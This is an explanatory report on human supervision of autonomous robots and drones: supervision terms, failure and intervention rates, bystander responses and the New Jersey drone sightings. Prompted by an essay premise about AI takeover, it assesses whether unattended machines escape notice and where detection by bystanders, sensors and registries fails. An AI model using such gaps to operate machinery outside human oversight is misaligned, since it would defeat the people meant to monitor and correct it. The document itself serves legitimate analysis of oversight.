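# Human supervision of autonomous robots and drones: why unattended machines are noticed and how monitoring finds them

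## What does it mean for a person to supervise a robot or drone?

A person supervises a robot or drone when they steer it, approve what it does, or watch it with the power to step in. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that millions of robots now work around the world, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. Many of them move without anyone touching the controls, though a person may still be supervising them. For example, pavement delivery robots drive themselves for most of a trip while staff in a control room, occasionally in another country, look after several at once.

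An unattended machine operates with no person controlling or watching it, on site or remotely. It may need help that nobody is there to give. Passers-by may wonder whose it is, and the law may require it to have an operator. Many people assume that someone would soon notice a sizeable machine in this position. Testing that assumption requires defining supervision first, because machines can be supervised to different degrees and can lose supervision partway through a trip.

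### One robot at a blocked pavement

Suppose a van and some bins block the path of a robot carrying groceries along a pavement. Such obstructions are ordinary, according to *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), an interview study with 15 people from the delivery-robot industry in five countries. A robot normally tries to find another route first, but the only detour this one finds is through the road.

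Under **teleoperation**, a person drives the machine from a distance. The operator looks through the robot's cameras and steers it off the kerb and round the van with a keyboard or a games controller. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the usual terms for automated driving, calls this "remote driving". SAE's scale of automation runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) classifies a level 4 vehicle as dropping to level 1 or 2 while the remote person drives. Teleoperation needs a fast video link and a person's whole attention, and the companies in the interview study preferred cheaper forms of help when those were enough.

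With a **human in the loop**, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves or commands it. The robot plans the detour by itself, then waits at the kerb. An operator checks the cameras for traffic and sends a "go" command, and the robot follows the detour. The phrase is also common in debates about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.

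With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The robot drives round the van without waiting for approval, but somebody at a screen sees it leave the pavement and could stop it. *Navigating the Last Mile* found that this kind of monitoring was the default at many companies, with one person following the video, speed, position and battery level of several robots. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively the fan-out. Being able to intervene matters as much as watching. One interviewee described a control centre where an observer can watch the robots but cannot act, and must report any trouble to an operator. The observer and operator together count as a human on the loop if the report arrives in time, but the observer alone does not.

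**Remote assistance** means that a person answers the machine's question or suggests a course, but the machine still does the driving. For example, when a robot stops behind a van and sends an alert, the operator draws a path on a map or marks where the kerb slopes down. The robot follows the suggestion and brakes by itself if a cyclist appears. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, SAE's definition does not require this help to be given in real time. They also point out that an operator might want to tell the robot that the object ahead is only an empty bag, but recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the standard leaves to the machine.

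The machine therefore keeps responsibility for its own safety while it waits for advice. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argued that frequent calls for help may be expensive but are not a safety problem. The safety problem, he argued, is a vehicle that should call but doesn't because it is "driving confused without realizing it"; the remote assistant then has no reason to check on it.

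With **no supervision**, the robot might wait behind the van, turn back or take to the road, and nobody reads any alert it sends. Some robots are designed to allow this. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, a briefing for American transport planners, defines a personal delivery device as one that can operate "with or without human supervision". Supervision can also be lost by accident. Seven of the 15 interviewees in *Navigating the Last Mile* named communications as a primary obstacle, with overloaded mobile networks and tall buildings among the causes. If a robot loses its only link to the control room and the operator has no colleague on the street, the robot is unattended until the link returns, even if the operator is still sitting at the screen.

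"Unattended" is easy to confuse with "autonomous operation", which European drone law defines as flight in which the remote pilot cannot intervene (European Union, 2025). A drone whose pilot can watch it but not redirect it is in autonomous operation, but it is not unattended because someone is still watching it.

The five arrangements overlap. Teleoperation and remote assistance are kinds of help, while "in" and "on" the loop describe whether the machine may act before a person does. The "go" command at the kerb, for example, is remote assistance and also puts a human in the loop. The terms are also used loosely. The trade magazine R&D World says the delivery company Coco keeps a human in the loop. Coco's remote pilots watch camera feeds and take control at busy junctions and construction zones, so by the stricter definitions they are on the loop and teleoperate when they take over.

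The claim that a human is "in the loop" is of little use unless it specifies which action the human controls. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set region, switches on its own radar and calculates how to reach the target. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, a person may have approved the robot's delivery but had no part in its swerve round the van.

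### Maps, boundaries and lines of sight

How much supervision a machine needs depends a good deal on where it is. A **prior map** is a detailed map made before operation, which a robot uses to work out its position. Earlier in 2026 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that the track was pre-mapped, the robot had a lane to itself, and a human crew followed in case something broke. Barez adds that self-driving cars also operate in a heavily mapped world. Even a new housing estate or a hospital corridor counts as unmapped if the machine has no map of it.

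The **operational design domain** is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated system. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's rules for self-driving cars, also includes the time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A mapped street can fall outside the domain when it snows. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) says in its guide to describing such domains that a level 4 vehicle requires no human intervention inside its domain, and a robotaxi is driverless in this sense.

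When a level 4 vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, or a part fails, it must bring itself to what the California rules call a minimal risk condition, in which it is stopped, stable and less likely to crash. This is a reasonable way for a car to end a trip on an empty hard shoulder, but a pavement robot that stops can block other people's way. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described a robot that got stuck while crossing a street and stopped all the traffic.

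A **geofence** is a software boundary that marks where a machine may or may not go. Depending on the system, crossing it may be impossible or may only set off a warning. Two official versions depend on people to act. The European Union's "geo-awareness" function detects that a drone may be about to breach an airspace limit and alerts the remote pilot. As the European rules define it, the function relies on the pilot to prevent the breach. In California, emergency officials can send an emergency geofencing message that identifies a location to leave or avoid, and the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to do so.

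**BVLOS** (beyond visual line of sight) means drone flight that the operator cannot follow by eye. The term does not indicate how much control the operator has, since even a pilot standing under a drone may be unable to change its course. A pilot may have full command of a drone over the horizon through its cameras and instruments, so a drone with no pilot in view may be under close supervision.

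### The claim under examination

The claim is about larger machines, meaning those big enough for someone to see, hear or track at a distance, from a parcel drone or a pavement robot to a humanoid, a car or a truck. There is no minimum weight, since a drone that nobody hears beside a motorway may be obvious in a quiet valley. The range is expanding to heavier vehicles. Under state rules approved on 28 April 2026, the California DMV lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

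Some people claim that such a machine attracts attention when it works alone outside mapped places. A strong version of this claim appears in arguments about whether an AI system could ever do without people. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* contains the premise that a conventional robotic infrastructure built by an AI "will be visible and attacked before completion". This premise concerns infrastructure on the scale of an industry, and it assumes that people who see the infrastructure will attack it, when they could fail to respond. A single robot in a lane is easier to miss than a factory complex, and it gives onlookers less reason to act.

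"Attracts attention" also covers three different things, which need different evidence.

- *People notice it.* Someone nearby sees or hears the machine and finds it odd enough to look twice, film it or report it.
- *Sensors register it.* A camera, microphone or radar picks it up, whether or not anyone is standing there.
- *Records show no authorised operator.* Someone checks a registry, permit or flight authorisation and finds no person or company entitled to be running the machine.

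It is easy to believe that people notice robots. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* draws on 117 TikTok videos of people encountering delivery robots and 2,067 comments on them. But a robot that everyone ignored leaves no video, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often people walk past. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a missing supervisor. Delivery robots usually have remote operators and people film them anyway, so the robot itself seems to attract the attention.

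The other two parts can also fail. A sensor helps only if it is in the right place and a person or program acts on its output. A registry helps only if it is complete and someone has a reason to consult it. Any one part can work while the others fail. Radar might detect a drone crossing farmland at night when nobody on the ground sees it. A stalled robot might draw a crowd in which nobody thinks to look up its permit. A car might be properly registered but have no one watching it.

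Operating outside mapped places can make a robot either more or less likely to be noticed. A robot without a map is more likely to get stuck and need help, which makes it more conspicuous. But some places are unmapped because few people go there, and these tend to have fewer bystanders and sensors. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the place, and the machine's size alone doesn't determine it.

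### From detecting a machine to knowing who controls it

Someone who notices a machine may still learn little about it. *Detecting* an object means knowing that something is there, for example from a radar echo, a hum or a shape on the pavement. *Classifying* it means knowing what kind of thing it is, such as a drone rather than a bird. *Identifying* it means knowing which individual machine it is, perhaps from a number plate, a serial number or Remote ID (a signal in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position). Working out who controls it is a further step, often called *attribution*.

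Identifying a drone's operator may not reveal who was flying it, even when everyone is obeying the law. *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a guidance page from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the drone operator as the person or organisation that owns or rents the drone, and the remote pilot as the person who flies it. A hobbyist is both. When a company sells drone services, the company is the operator and an employee is the pilot, so an entry naming the company would not show which employee was flying.

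When an attacker hijacks a registered robot, the person controlling it is no longer its owner or lawful operator. Vermeer and colleagues expect that criminals could use hijacked robots to lower their own risk of injury or identification. An investigator who correctly read the serial number of such a robot would find its owner, who may not have known what it was doing.

A registry can show which company is responsible for the robot behind the van, but not whether anyone there is supervising it at that moment. A passer-by can't tell either, because a robot waiting for an operator's "go" looks the same as a stopped robot that nobody is watching. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* suggests that robots should explain unexpected behaviour and signal when they need human help. Such a signal would tell the passer-by that the robot was stuck,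 but not whether anyone in a control room knew.

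## Why do robots need human help outside mapped places?

Self-driving vehicles generally stop when their software is unsure how to proceed (Fortune, 2025). Engineers usually intend these stops, but a person may then have to get the vehicle moving again. A prior map prevents many of these stops because it gives the robot the positions of kerbs, crossings and doorways before the trip begins. Without one, the robot has to work out its surroundings as it goes, and more of what it meets will be unclear. Robots also need help when they run out of charge, tip over or reach a closed door, and a map cannot prevent these problems.

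### Finding a position on a prior map

Satellite positioning alone is often too inaccurate for navigating a pavement. An ordinary receiver is accurate to a few metres in the open and less accurate among tall buildings, which block and reflect the signals. On a pavement 2 m wide, an error of a few metres can put the robot's estimated position in the road or inside a shop. A robot that already has a map of the area can estimate its position more accurately by comparing its sensor readings with those expected at each place on the map.

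One long-established method is Monte Carlo localisation. The software keeps hundreds or thousands of candidate positions and repeats three steps.

1. *Move.* The wheel sensors register 2 m of forward travel, so the software shifts every candidate forward by 2 m, plus a small random amount because wheels slip.
2. *Compare.* A laser scanner (lidar) measures 7 m to a bus shelter. The software works out how far each candidate is from the shelter on the map, and gives more weight to candidates whose distance is close to 7 m.
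3. *Resample.* The software drops most of the low-weight candidates and makes copies of the high-weight ones.

Suppose the map puts the shelter 60 m along the street, and the candidate positions are at 51, 52, 53 and 54 m. Their distances to the shelter are 9, 8, 7 and 6 m, so if the scanner reads 7 m, the candidate at 53 m fits best. The weight of a candidate *x* is proportional to *p*(*z* | *x*, *m*), the probability of getting reading *z* at position *x* on map *m*. If the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the candidate at 53 m gets about 79% of the weight, its two neighbours get about 11% each, and the one at 51 m gets almost none. A real scan contains hundreds of distances, so the candidates soon cluster tightly.

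A robot can locate itself on a map only if the street still resembles it and parts of the street differ from one another. A terrace of identical front doors can produce several clusters of likely positions, and scaffolding can hide a wall that the software uses to locate the robot. The worst case is a tight cluster in the wrong place, because the robot then has a precise but false position and nothing triggers a call for help.

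### Building a map along the way

A robot without a prior map can build one as it moves and use it to track its own position, which engineers call simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The starting point becomes the origin of the map. The robot's sensors record nearby features such as corners and tree trunks. The software estimates how far and in what direction the robot has moved from the rotation of its wheels and from how those features shift between scans, then adds new features to the map.

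The software places each new feature relative to the robot's estimated position, so any error in the estimate enters the map. The next estimate relies on that map, so the errors build up into what is called drift.

If a robot's estimated position drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the error after 1 km is 10 m, five times the width of a 2 m pavement. A robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of this pavement has 0.7 m of clearance on each side, so trouble can begin after 70 m, when the drift reaches 0.7 m. A one-degree error in the estimated heading shifts the estimated position sideways by about 1.7 m for every 100 m travelled.

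After 70 m, the robot can still keep to the pavement even if its estimated position is well out, because its cameras can see the kerb directly. It is more likely to take the wrong side street, or to look for a dropped kerb 10 m too early, than to fall off the kerb.

Drift shrinks when the robot returns to a place already on its map. The software recognises the place, finds that its estimate is, say, 10 m off, and spreads the correction back along the route. Engineers call this loop closure. It helps a robot that circles a building, but not one making a single outward trip to a new address. Outdoors, satellite fixes can stop the error from growing without limit, but they are little help in a basement car park.

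Some newer systems navigate by pictures instead of a measured map. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) tested several navigation programs on a simulated delivery robot. Three of the programs steer by comparing the camera view with a series of images taken along a route that a person had demonstrated. When the robot left this route to make a sharp turn or avoid a pedestrian, which is routine for a pavement robot, the view no longer matched the images and the program could not recover. One of the three programs ran out of time in 84% of its runs, and another in 78%.

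### Other things that stop a machine

A robot may know its position to the centimetre and still be unable to move on. Lidar measures the shape of a surface but not whether it will bear weight, so it can register long grass on firm ground as a wall and a deep puddle as a flat surface. Kerbs are easier to recognise, but a small wheeled robot can't climb a high one. Most delivery robots have no arms, so they can't get past a closed door.

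Places that robots use regularly often have arrangements for such obstacles. Serve Robotics' 2025 *Form 10-K*, the annual report of an American delivery-robot company, describes hospital robots that ride lifts and enter secured areas using badge readers. Somebody at the hospital had to give the robots that access. In an unfamiliar building, the robot would have to wait for someone to open the door.

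People also do things that a robot can't predict from a map. Police in Austin, Texas, say robotaxis have failed to recognise funeral processions and driven into areas officers had closed, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation. Barez points out that kitchens and hospital rooms have no equivalent of the traffic lights and road rules that make a busy street fairly predictable.

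Even a familiar road can change. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into motorway construction zones. The company blamed a software fault. The cars did not stop and call for help, so a count of stops would miss this kind of failure.

Losing communications makes every other problem worse because the robot can no longer reach the person who could solve it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven American self-driving companies, found that several design their vehicles to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot contact remote staff quickly enough. The report points out that this assumes the car can pull over without remote help.

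Falls are a particular problem for humanoids, which need to balance even to stand still. If a motor fails, the robot may collapse and be unable to get up. Wheeled robots fall less often, but few can right themselves.

### An energy budget

A 1 kWh battery can supply an average of 200 W for five hours. At 0.94 m/s, the average speed of the real delivery robot that Kim and colleagues tested, a robot would travel about 17 km in that time. If it must return by itself, it can go only half that distance from its starting point. If it also keeps 20% of its charge in reserve, its furthest destination is less than 7 km away.

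The 200 W figure is realistic for a machine of this size. On a real pavement, Kim and colleagues measured an average mechanical power of 138 W, which excludes the computers, sensors and motor losses. Their simulation of the same robot had given only 20 W. A power budget based on simulation can therefore be far too optimistic.

Commercial robots can do better than this example. Serve says its third-generation robots travel up to 77 km on one charge, at up to 18 km/h. But they still depend on a depot, where they start each day and return at night for charging and maintenance.

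Waiting uses energy too. Suppose the computers, sensors and radio account for 80 W of the 200 W. A robot that gets stuck with a full battery has twelve and a half hours before it shuts down, and one with half its charge has little more than six. While stuck, it can't reach a compatible charger, and once it shuts down, it can no longer call for help.

Robots run out of power even at companies with plenty of staff. On 4 July 2026, before San Francisco's fireworks, several stalled Waymos ran out of power in heavy traffic. Tow trucks could not reach them, and the cars stayed there for two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

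### How often machines stop or ask for help

Companies know how often their machines call for help, but they rarely publish it. All seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo (2026) reports that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and that its cars drive over four million miles a week. Even if those agents were never idle, they could give at most about 11 seconds of help per mile. Within that limit, the cars could be making many short requests or a few long ones.

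CPUC, the commission that licenses robotaxi services in California, once noted that neither of its programmes required detailed information about cars that had stopped when they should have been moving. A 2024 decision by the commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the commission, objected that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the assistance had been necessary. The filing covers one exceptional day, the day of a power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 such stops in the affected area. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the remaining cars. Waymo still claims confidentiality for its routine figures.

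California's count of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system during testing, is the closest thing to a public data series on how often autonomous cars need human help. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, reports that Waymo's test cars averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025 and Zoox's averaged 60,682. Nuro's averaged 646, down from 2,044 the year before. These figures are a poor basis for ranking companies because the companies test on different roads, and a driver who takes over as a precaution adds to the count even if the car would not have needed help.

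There is much less evidence on pavement robots. Serve reports that remote staff help its robots at junctions and in conditions they can't navigate, and that staff go out "on less frequent occasions" to fetch robots that are damaged or low on charge. Serve had over 2,000 robots at the end of 2025, so there could still be many of these trips.

Kim and colleagues put CANVAS, their best-performing navigation program, on a Segway delivery robot and ran it eight times along an urban pavement, averaging 116 m per run. Two runs ended with the robot needing physical help, and in a third it reached the destination with spoiled cargo. The failures involved plants or a fence, both common obstacles. With only eight runs, the true share needing physical help could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

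| Setting | Distance | Event counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo test cars, California, 2025 (Consumer Watchdog) | 5.39 million km | 174 takeovers by a driver | One per 31,000 km |
| Zoox test cars, California, 2025 (Consumer Watchdog) | 1.95 million km | 20 takeovers by a driver | One per 98,000 km |
| Nuro test cars, California, 2025 (Consumer Watchdog) | 254,000 km | 244 takeovers by a driver | One per 1,040 km |
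| Delivery robot on a real pavement (Kim and colleagues) | 0.93 km in 8 runs | 2 cases of physical help | One per 0.47 km |
| Same program in simulation (Kim and colleagues) | 9.0 km in 100 runs | 20 cases of physical help | One per 0.45 km |

The pavement robot needed help over 2,000 times as often per kilometre as Nuro's cars, which had the worst record of the three. It would be wrong to attribute this difference to maps, because the cars come from companies that have spent years on particular cities, while the robot was running a research program. A takeover by a driver already in the seat also differs from a rescue on foot.

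Comparable public intervention rates are scarce for off-road vehicles and for humanoids in unfamiliar buildings. A rate from one off-road site is a poor guide to other sites or conditions, since a vehicle that easily crosses a dry field may sink in it after rain. Humanoid demonstrations usually come with a finishing time or a video, but neither shows how often a person intervened.

### What the Beijing half-marathon leaves out

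The humanoid that won the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, which was an achievement. But it ran on a pre-mapped track in a separate lane, with a support crew, and the organisers provided a good deal of other help.

A week before the race, more than 70 teams joined a full rehearsal covering navigation and emergency response, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). Barriers or planted strips separated the robots from the human runners. On race day, the robots started 30 seconds apart. A judge in a golf cart followed each one and recorded battery swaps, penalties and rule violations, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The route also had aid stations.

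Only about 40% of the teams used autonomous navigation. The organisers multiplied the other teams' times by 1.2, which decided the result. A remote-controlled robot finished faster than the winner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026), but the adjustment raised its time to just under 58 minutes.

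The winner also needed help. It hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and crossed the line only after staff made adjustments, according to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026). BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reported that teams could pick up robots that crashed and that one robot left on a stretcher.

The winner therefore covered 21 km at remarkable speed, but on a course that people had prepared. Without a crew, it would probably have been left lying next to a barricade within sight of the finish. The course had more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections, so it was a fair test of running, but a much weaker test of coping in a place that nobody had prepared.

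### Why a stopped machine is conspicuous

A robot moving at 1 m/s passes a 20 m wide shopfront in 20 seconds. If it stops there for 20 minutes, it is in view for 60 times as long, and many more people have a chance to see it. A stop of that length is plausible. According to GSMinfo's summary, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each robotaxi hold-up takes about 20 minutes to resolve. The estimate is second-hand and concerns vehicles whose company is trying to move them.

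A stopped machine also gets in the way. A robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of a 2 m pavement leaves 0.7 m on either side, less than the 0.9 m or so that a wheelchair user needs. Stopping on a fast road can be far more dangerous. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 in San Francisco. The car was not qualified for motorways, so the road was outside its operational design domain, and it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no hard shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the crash and concludes that Waymo's mistakes are almost always ones of excessive caution, but a cautious stop can still endanger other road users.

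Finally, someone may have to retrieve the machine. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo's ordinary remote assistants cannot drive its cars, and that only a separate team in the United States could move a stopped one remotely. If that fails, a person has to go to the car. An unattended machine has no recovery team, so it stays where it is until a stranger or an official deals with it. Whether a stranger bothers depends on more than how long they have to look.

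People notice a stuck machine mainly when it gets in their way. A driverless car that pulls into a legal parking space looks like any other parked car, and a robot stuck in a wood may be there for weeks before anyone walks past.

### How far better navigation weakens the argument

A simulation by Kim and colleagues provides some of the evidence for this argument, but also the best evidence against it. They compared CANVAS, which used only a camera and satellite positioning, with a conventional robot that used lidar and a prebuilt map. CANVAS delivered its cargo on time and intact in 70% of runs, compared with 43% for the map-based robot. The map-based robot also needed physical help more often, in 33% of runs compared with 20%, so a good map did not remove the need for human help.

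I would not, however, read this as a win in an unfamiliar place.

CANVAS was trained on about 41 hours of recordings of people driving the robot for the benchmark, so it had plenty of human guidance in advance. The eight real-world runs come closer to testing it somewhere new, and in those runs the robot also used lidar to work out its position.

General-purpose robot models, which are single AI models that learn from many kinds of robots and tasks, are improving too. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, describe the model π0.5 as impressive in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. They add that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks, and do worse with new objects, instructions and surroundings. Working in a new kitchen shows progress with unfamiliar places, but it is weaker evidence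 that a robot could do an unfamiliar job there. An unattended robot would probably have to handle unfamiliar jobs as well as unfamiliar places.

Progress can also be quick. At the first Beijing race in 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), from the Chinese state-media outlet China Today. Only six teams finished, and each took more than two and a half hours. A year later, dozens of teams entered robots that navigated by themselves. Waymo and Zoox improved their disengagement rates between 2024 and 2025, although Nuro's got worse.

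The need for help matters more the longer a robot has to keep going. Suppose a robot needs physical help once every *L* kilometres on average, and that these events are independent. Its chance of covering *d* kilometres without help is then *e*^(−*d*/*L*). At the rate in the pavement trial, where *L* is about 0.47 km, the chance of completing 1 km without help is about 12%. If engineers increased *L* more than 200-fold, to 100 km, the robot would complete a 5 km errand without help 95% of the time. But if it travelled 20 km a day, it would have only a 25% chance of getting through a week without help.

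Better navigation therefore greatly weakens the argument that robots need human help on short trips. A robot may soon be able to finish a single errand in an unfamiliar neighbourhood with nobody watching. The argument is stronger for machines that must work for weeks, because they will eventually need charging, repairs or lifting back onto their wheels, which better navigation can't provide. Other machines might one day do that work, but they would need maintenance too.

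## How do bystanders respond to a machine with nobody in charge?

Most people who pass a stuck robot walk on. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) comes close to testing this. Researchers put a delivery-style robot, about 60 cm high and labelled "on delivery", on a university campus where no such robots operated. It drove up to a puddle with leaves in it and stopped. A screen behind a peephole showed an explanation of the problem and a request for help. The robot appeared unsupervised, but two researchers were secretly controlling it. Passers-by helped it 29 times in 15.5 hours.

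| Site | Hours | Estimated passers-by | Times someone helped | Per 1,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the corner of the campus | 6.5 | 2,850 | 14 | 4.9 |
| Main path to public transport | 5.5 | 9,300 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 1,050 | 5 | 4.8 |

The passer-by totals are rough because they are scaled up from a 15-minute count at each site. Some people probably walked past more than once, and 17 of the 29 cases involved groups.

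The main path had nearly four times the foot traffic of the pavement, but people there helped slightly less often per hour, although the robot on the path had a waving flag and, on some days, a beep to attract attention. More people glanced at the robot when it beeped, but this did not significantly increase further engagement.

A machine in a crowd can get help quickly even if each passer-by is unlikely to help. If each person helps with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the main path's rate, this chance reaches 50% after about 650 people have passed, which took 23 minutes there. On a lane with 20 walkers an hour, reaching the same chance would take about seven hours, even at the pavement's higher rate.

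The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and moved on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine thought it might be stuck but left it anyway. Five of them saw it as someone else's property, three felt unqualified to intervene, and one expected the university to send staff. These nine people assumed that somebody was responsible for the robot, which is reasonable for most robots but would be wrong for an unattended one.

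Some bystanders look for the person in charge. On the campus, several passers-by looked around after noticing the robot, and one reported looking for the person testing it. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a video study of robotic rubbish bins, found the same first reaction in some pedestrians. Strangers also gathered to work out whose the bins were and what they were for.

Most of the campus helpers told the robot to keep going, a few cleared its path, and two pushed it forward. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) describes earlier observations of passers-by clearing snow in front of a delivery robot or giving it a gentle push. These people could all help without knowing who was running the machine. Bystanders can therefore do part of a recovery team's job, and a robot they free is soon out of sight. The campus study counted offers of help, not calls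 to the police or a company, so it doesn't show how often bystanders report a robot.

### Touching and damaging robots

People also show less restraint with robots than they would with strangers. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked beside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. They saw people fiddle with the robots' antennas and, in one district, casually open the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

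A few people are hostile, although some in the study of robotic bins hugged them. In one clip from that study, a man looked round as soon as he saw the bins and asked passers-by who was in charge. The encounter turned violent, and the researchers inferred from his language that he associated the robots with surveillance.

The best-known case is hitchBOT, a talking robot that could not travel by itself and relied on strangers for lifts. It crossed Canada this way in 2014. Many people had looked after it by the time somebody destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015, about two weeks into a trip across the United States.

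Robotaxis have also been attacked. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. One case doesn't show how often such attacks happen. The campus figures are a poor guide to robotaxis, because pedestrians can't easily push a stuck car out of a puddle. People may also treat a security robot differently, since its job is to watch them.

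### The New Jersey sightings

Drone sightings are easier to check, because investigators can compare them with flight records. On 18 November 2024, people in New Jersey began reporting drones near sensitive sites. They made so many emergency calls that the FBI opened a separate tip line on 3 December. On 14 December, officials on the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024) said that the line had received about 5,000 tips, of which fewer than 100 had produced leads worth investigating.

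The FBI mapped the sightings and found that they matched the approach routes into Newark, JFK and LaGuardia airports. Observation teams using radar and video concluded that all the large fixed-wing "drones" were crewed aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security had also sent New Jersey's police a drone-detection radar and camera, which had detected nothing unusual.

Two days later, four federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful commercial, hobbyist and police drones, along with planes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones, according to a statement quoted by the American broadcaster WOKV. In January 2025 the new administration emphasised the real drones. Its press secretary said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised large numbers of them "for research and various other reasons", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Says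 There’s No Problem With Drones Over New Jersey* (2025). Shore News Network's *Details of New Jersey's 2024 Drone Outbreak Still Remain Largely Unexplained* points out that investigators never published a sighting-by-sighting account, so nobody outside government can tell how many reports fell into each category.

The tips were clearly a poor guide to what investigators needed to pursue, but this doesn't mean that 98% of the witnesses were mistaken. Someone could accurately report a hobbyist's lawful drone and still give the FBI nothing to investigate. A lead also did not confirm that the witness had seen a drone.

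The mistakes had consequences. On 26 November, firefighters warned a medical helicopter away from a car crash because they thought they saw three drones nearby. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes slides in which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) matched the "drones" to three commercial aircraft approaching a local airfield. People also pointed lasers at aircraft in New Jersey 59 times in December 2024, compared with 49 times in all of 2023, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Newly released federal documents explain New Jersey drone sightings*.

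### Why people misjudge lights in the sky

The firefighters saw three lights hovering in formation. According to the TSA, the aircraft were in fact flying straight towards them.

An observer can't tell an object's size or distance from the angle it covers alone. For small angles, that angle in radians is roughly the object's width divided by its distance. An airliner 36 m wide and 10 km away covers about 0.2 degrees, and so does a drone 36 cm wide at 100 m. Apparent speed also depends on distance, so an airliner crossing the view at 70 m/s from 7 km away appears to move as fast as a drone crossing at 1 m/s from 100 m.

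An approaching aircraft is particularly deceptive because it barely moves across the sky. An airliner flying straight at an observer from 10 km away at 70 m/s comes 2.1 km closer in 30 seconds, but its apparent width grows only from about 0.21 to 0.26 degrees, so the observer sees a bright light that seems to stay still.

By day, trees, buildings and the recognisable shape of an aeroplane help people judge distance. At night, people may see only lights, and they can mistake the lights of separate aircraft for the corners of one large aircraft. A lone star can seem to drift because people are bad at judging whether a point of light in darkness is still. Psychologists call this illusion the autokinetic effect.

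The TSA explained reports of drone swarms over the ocean in a similar way. Aircraft landing at JFK flew a large S-shaped path off the coast, so they seemed almost to hover as they flew towards land and then away from it. One report came from a Coast Guard crew, and the White House concluded that the crew had seen passenger jets.

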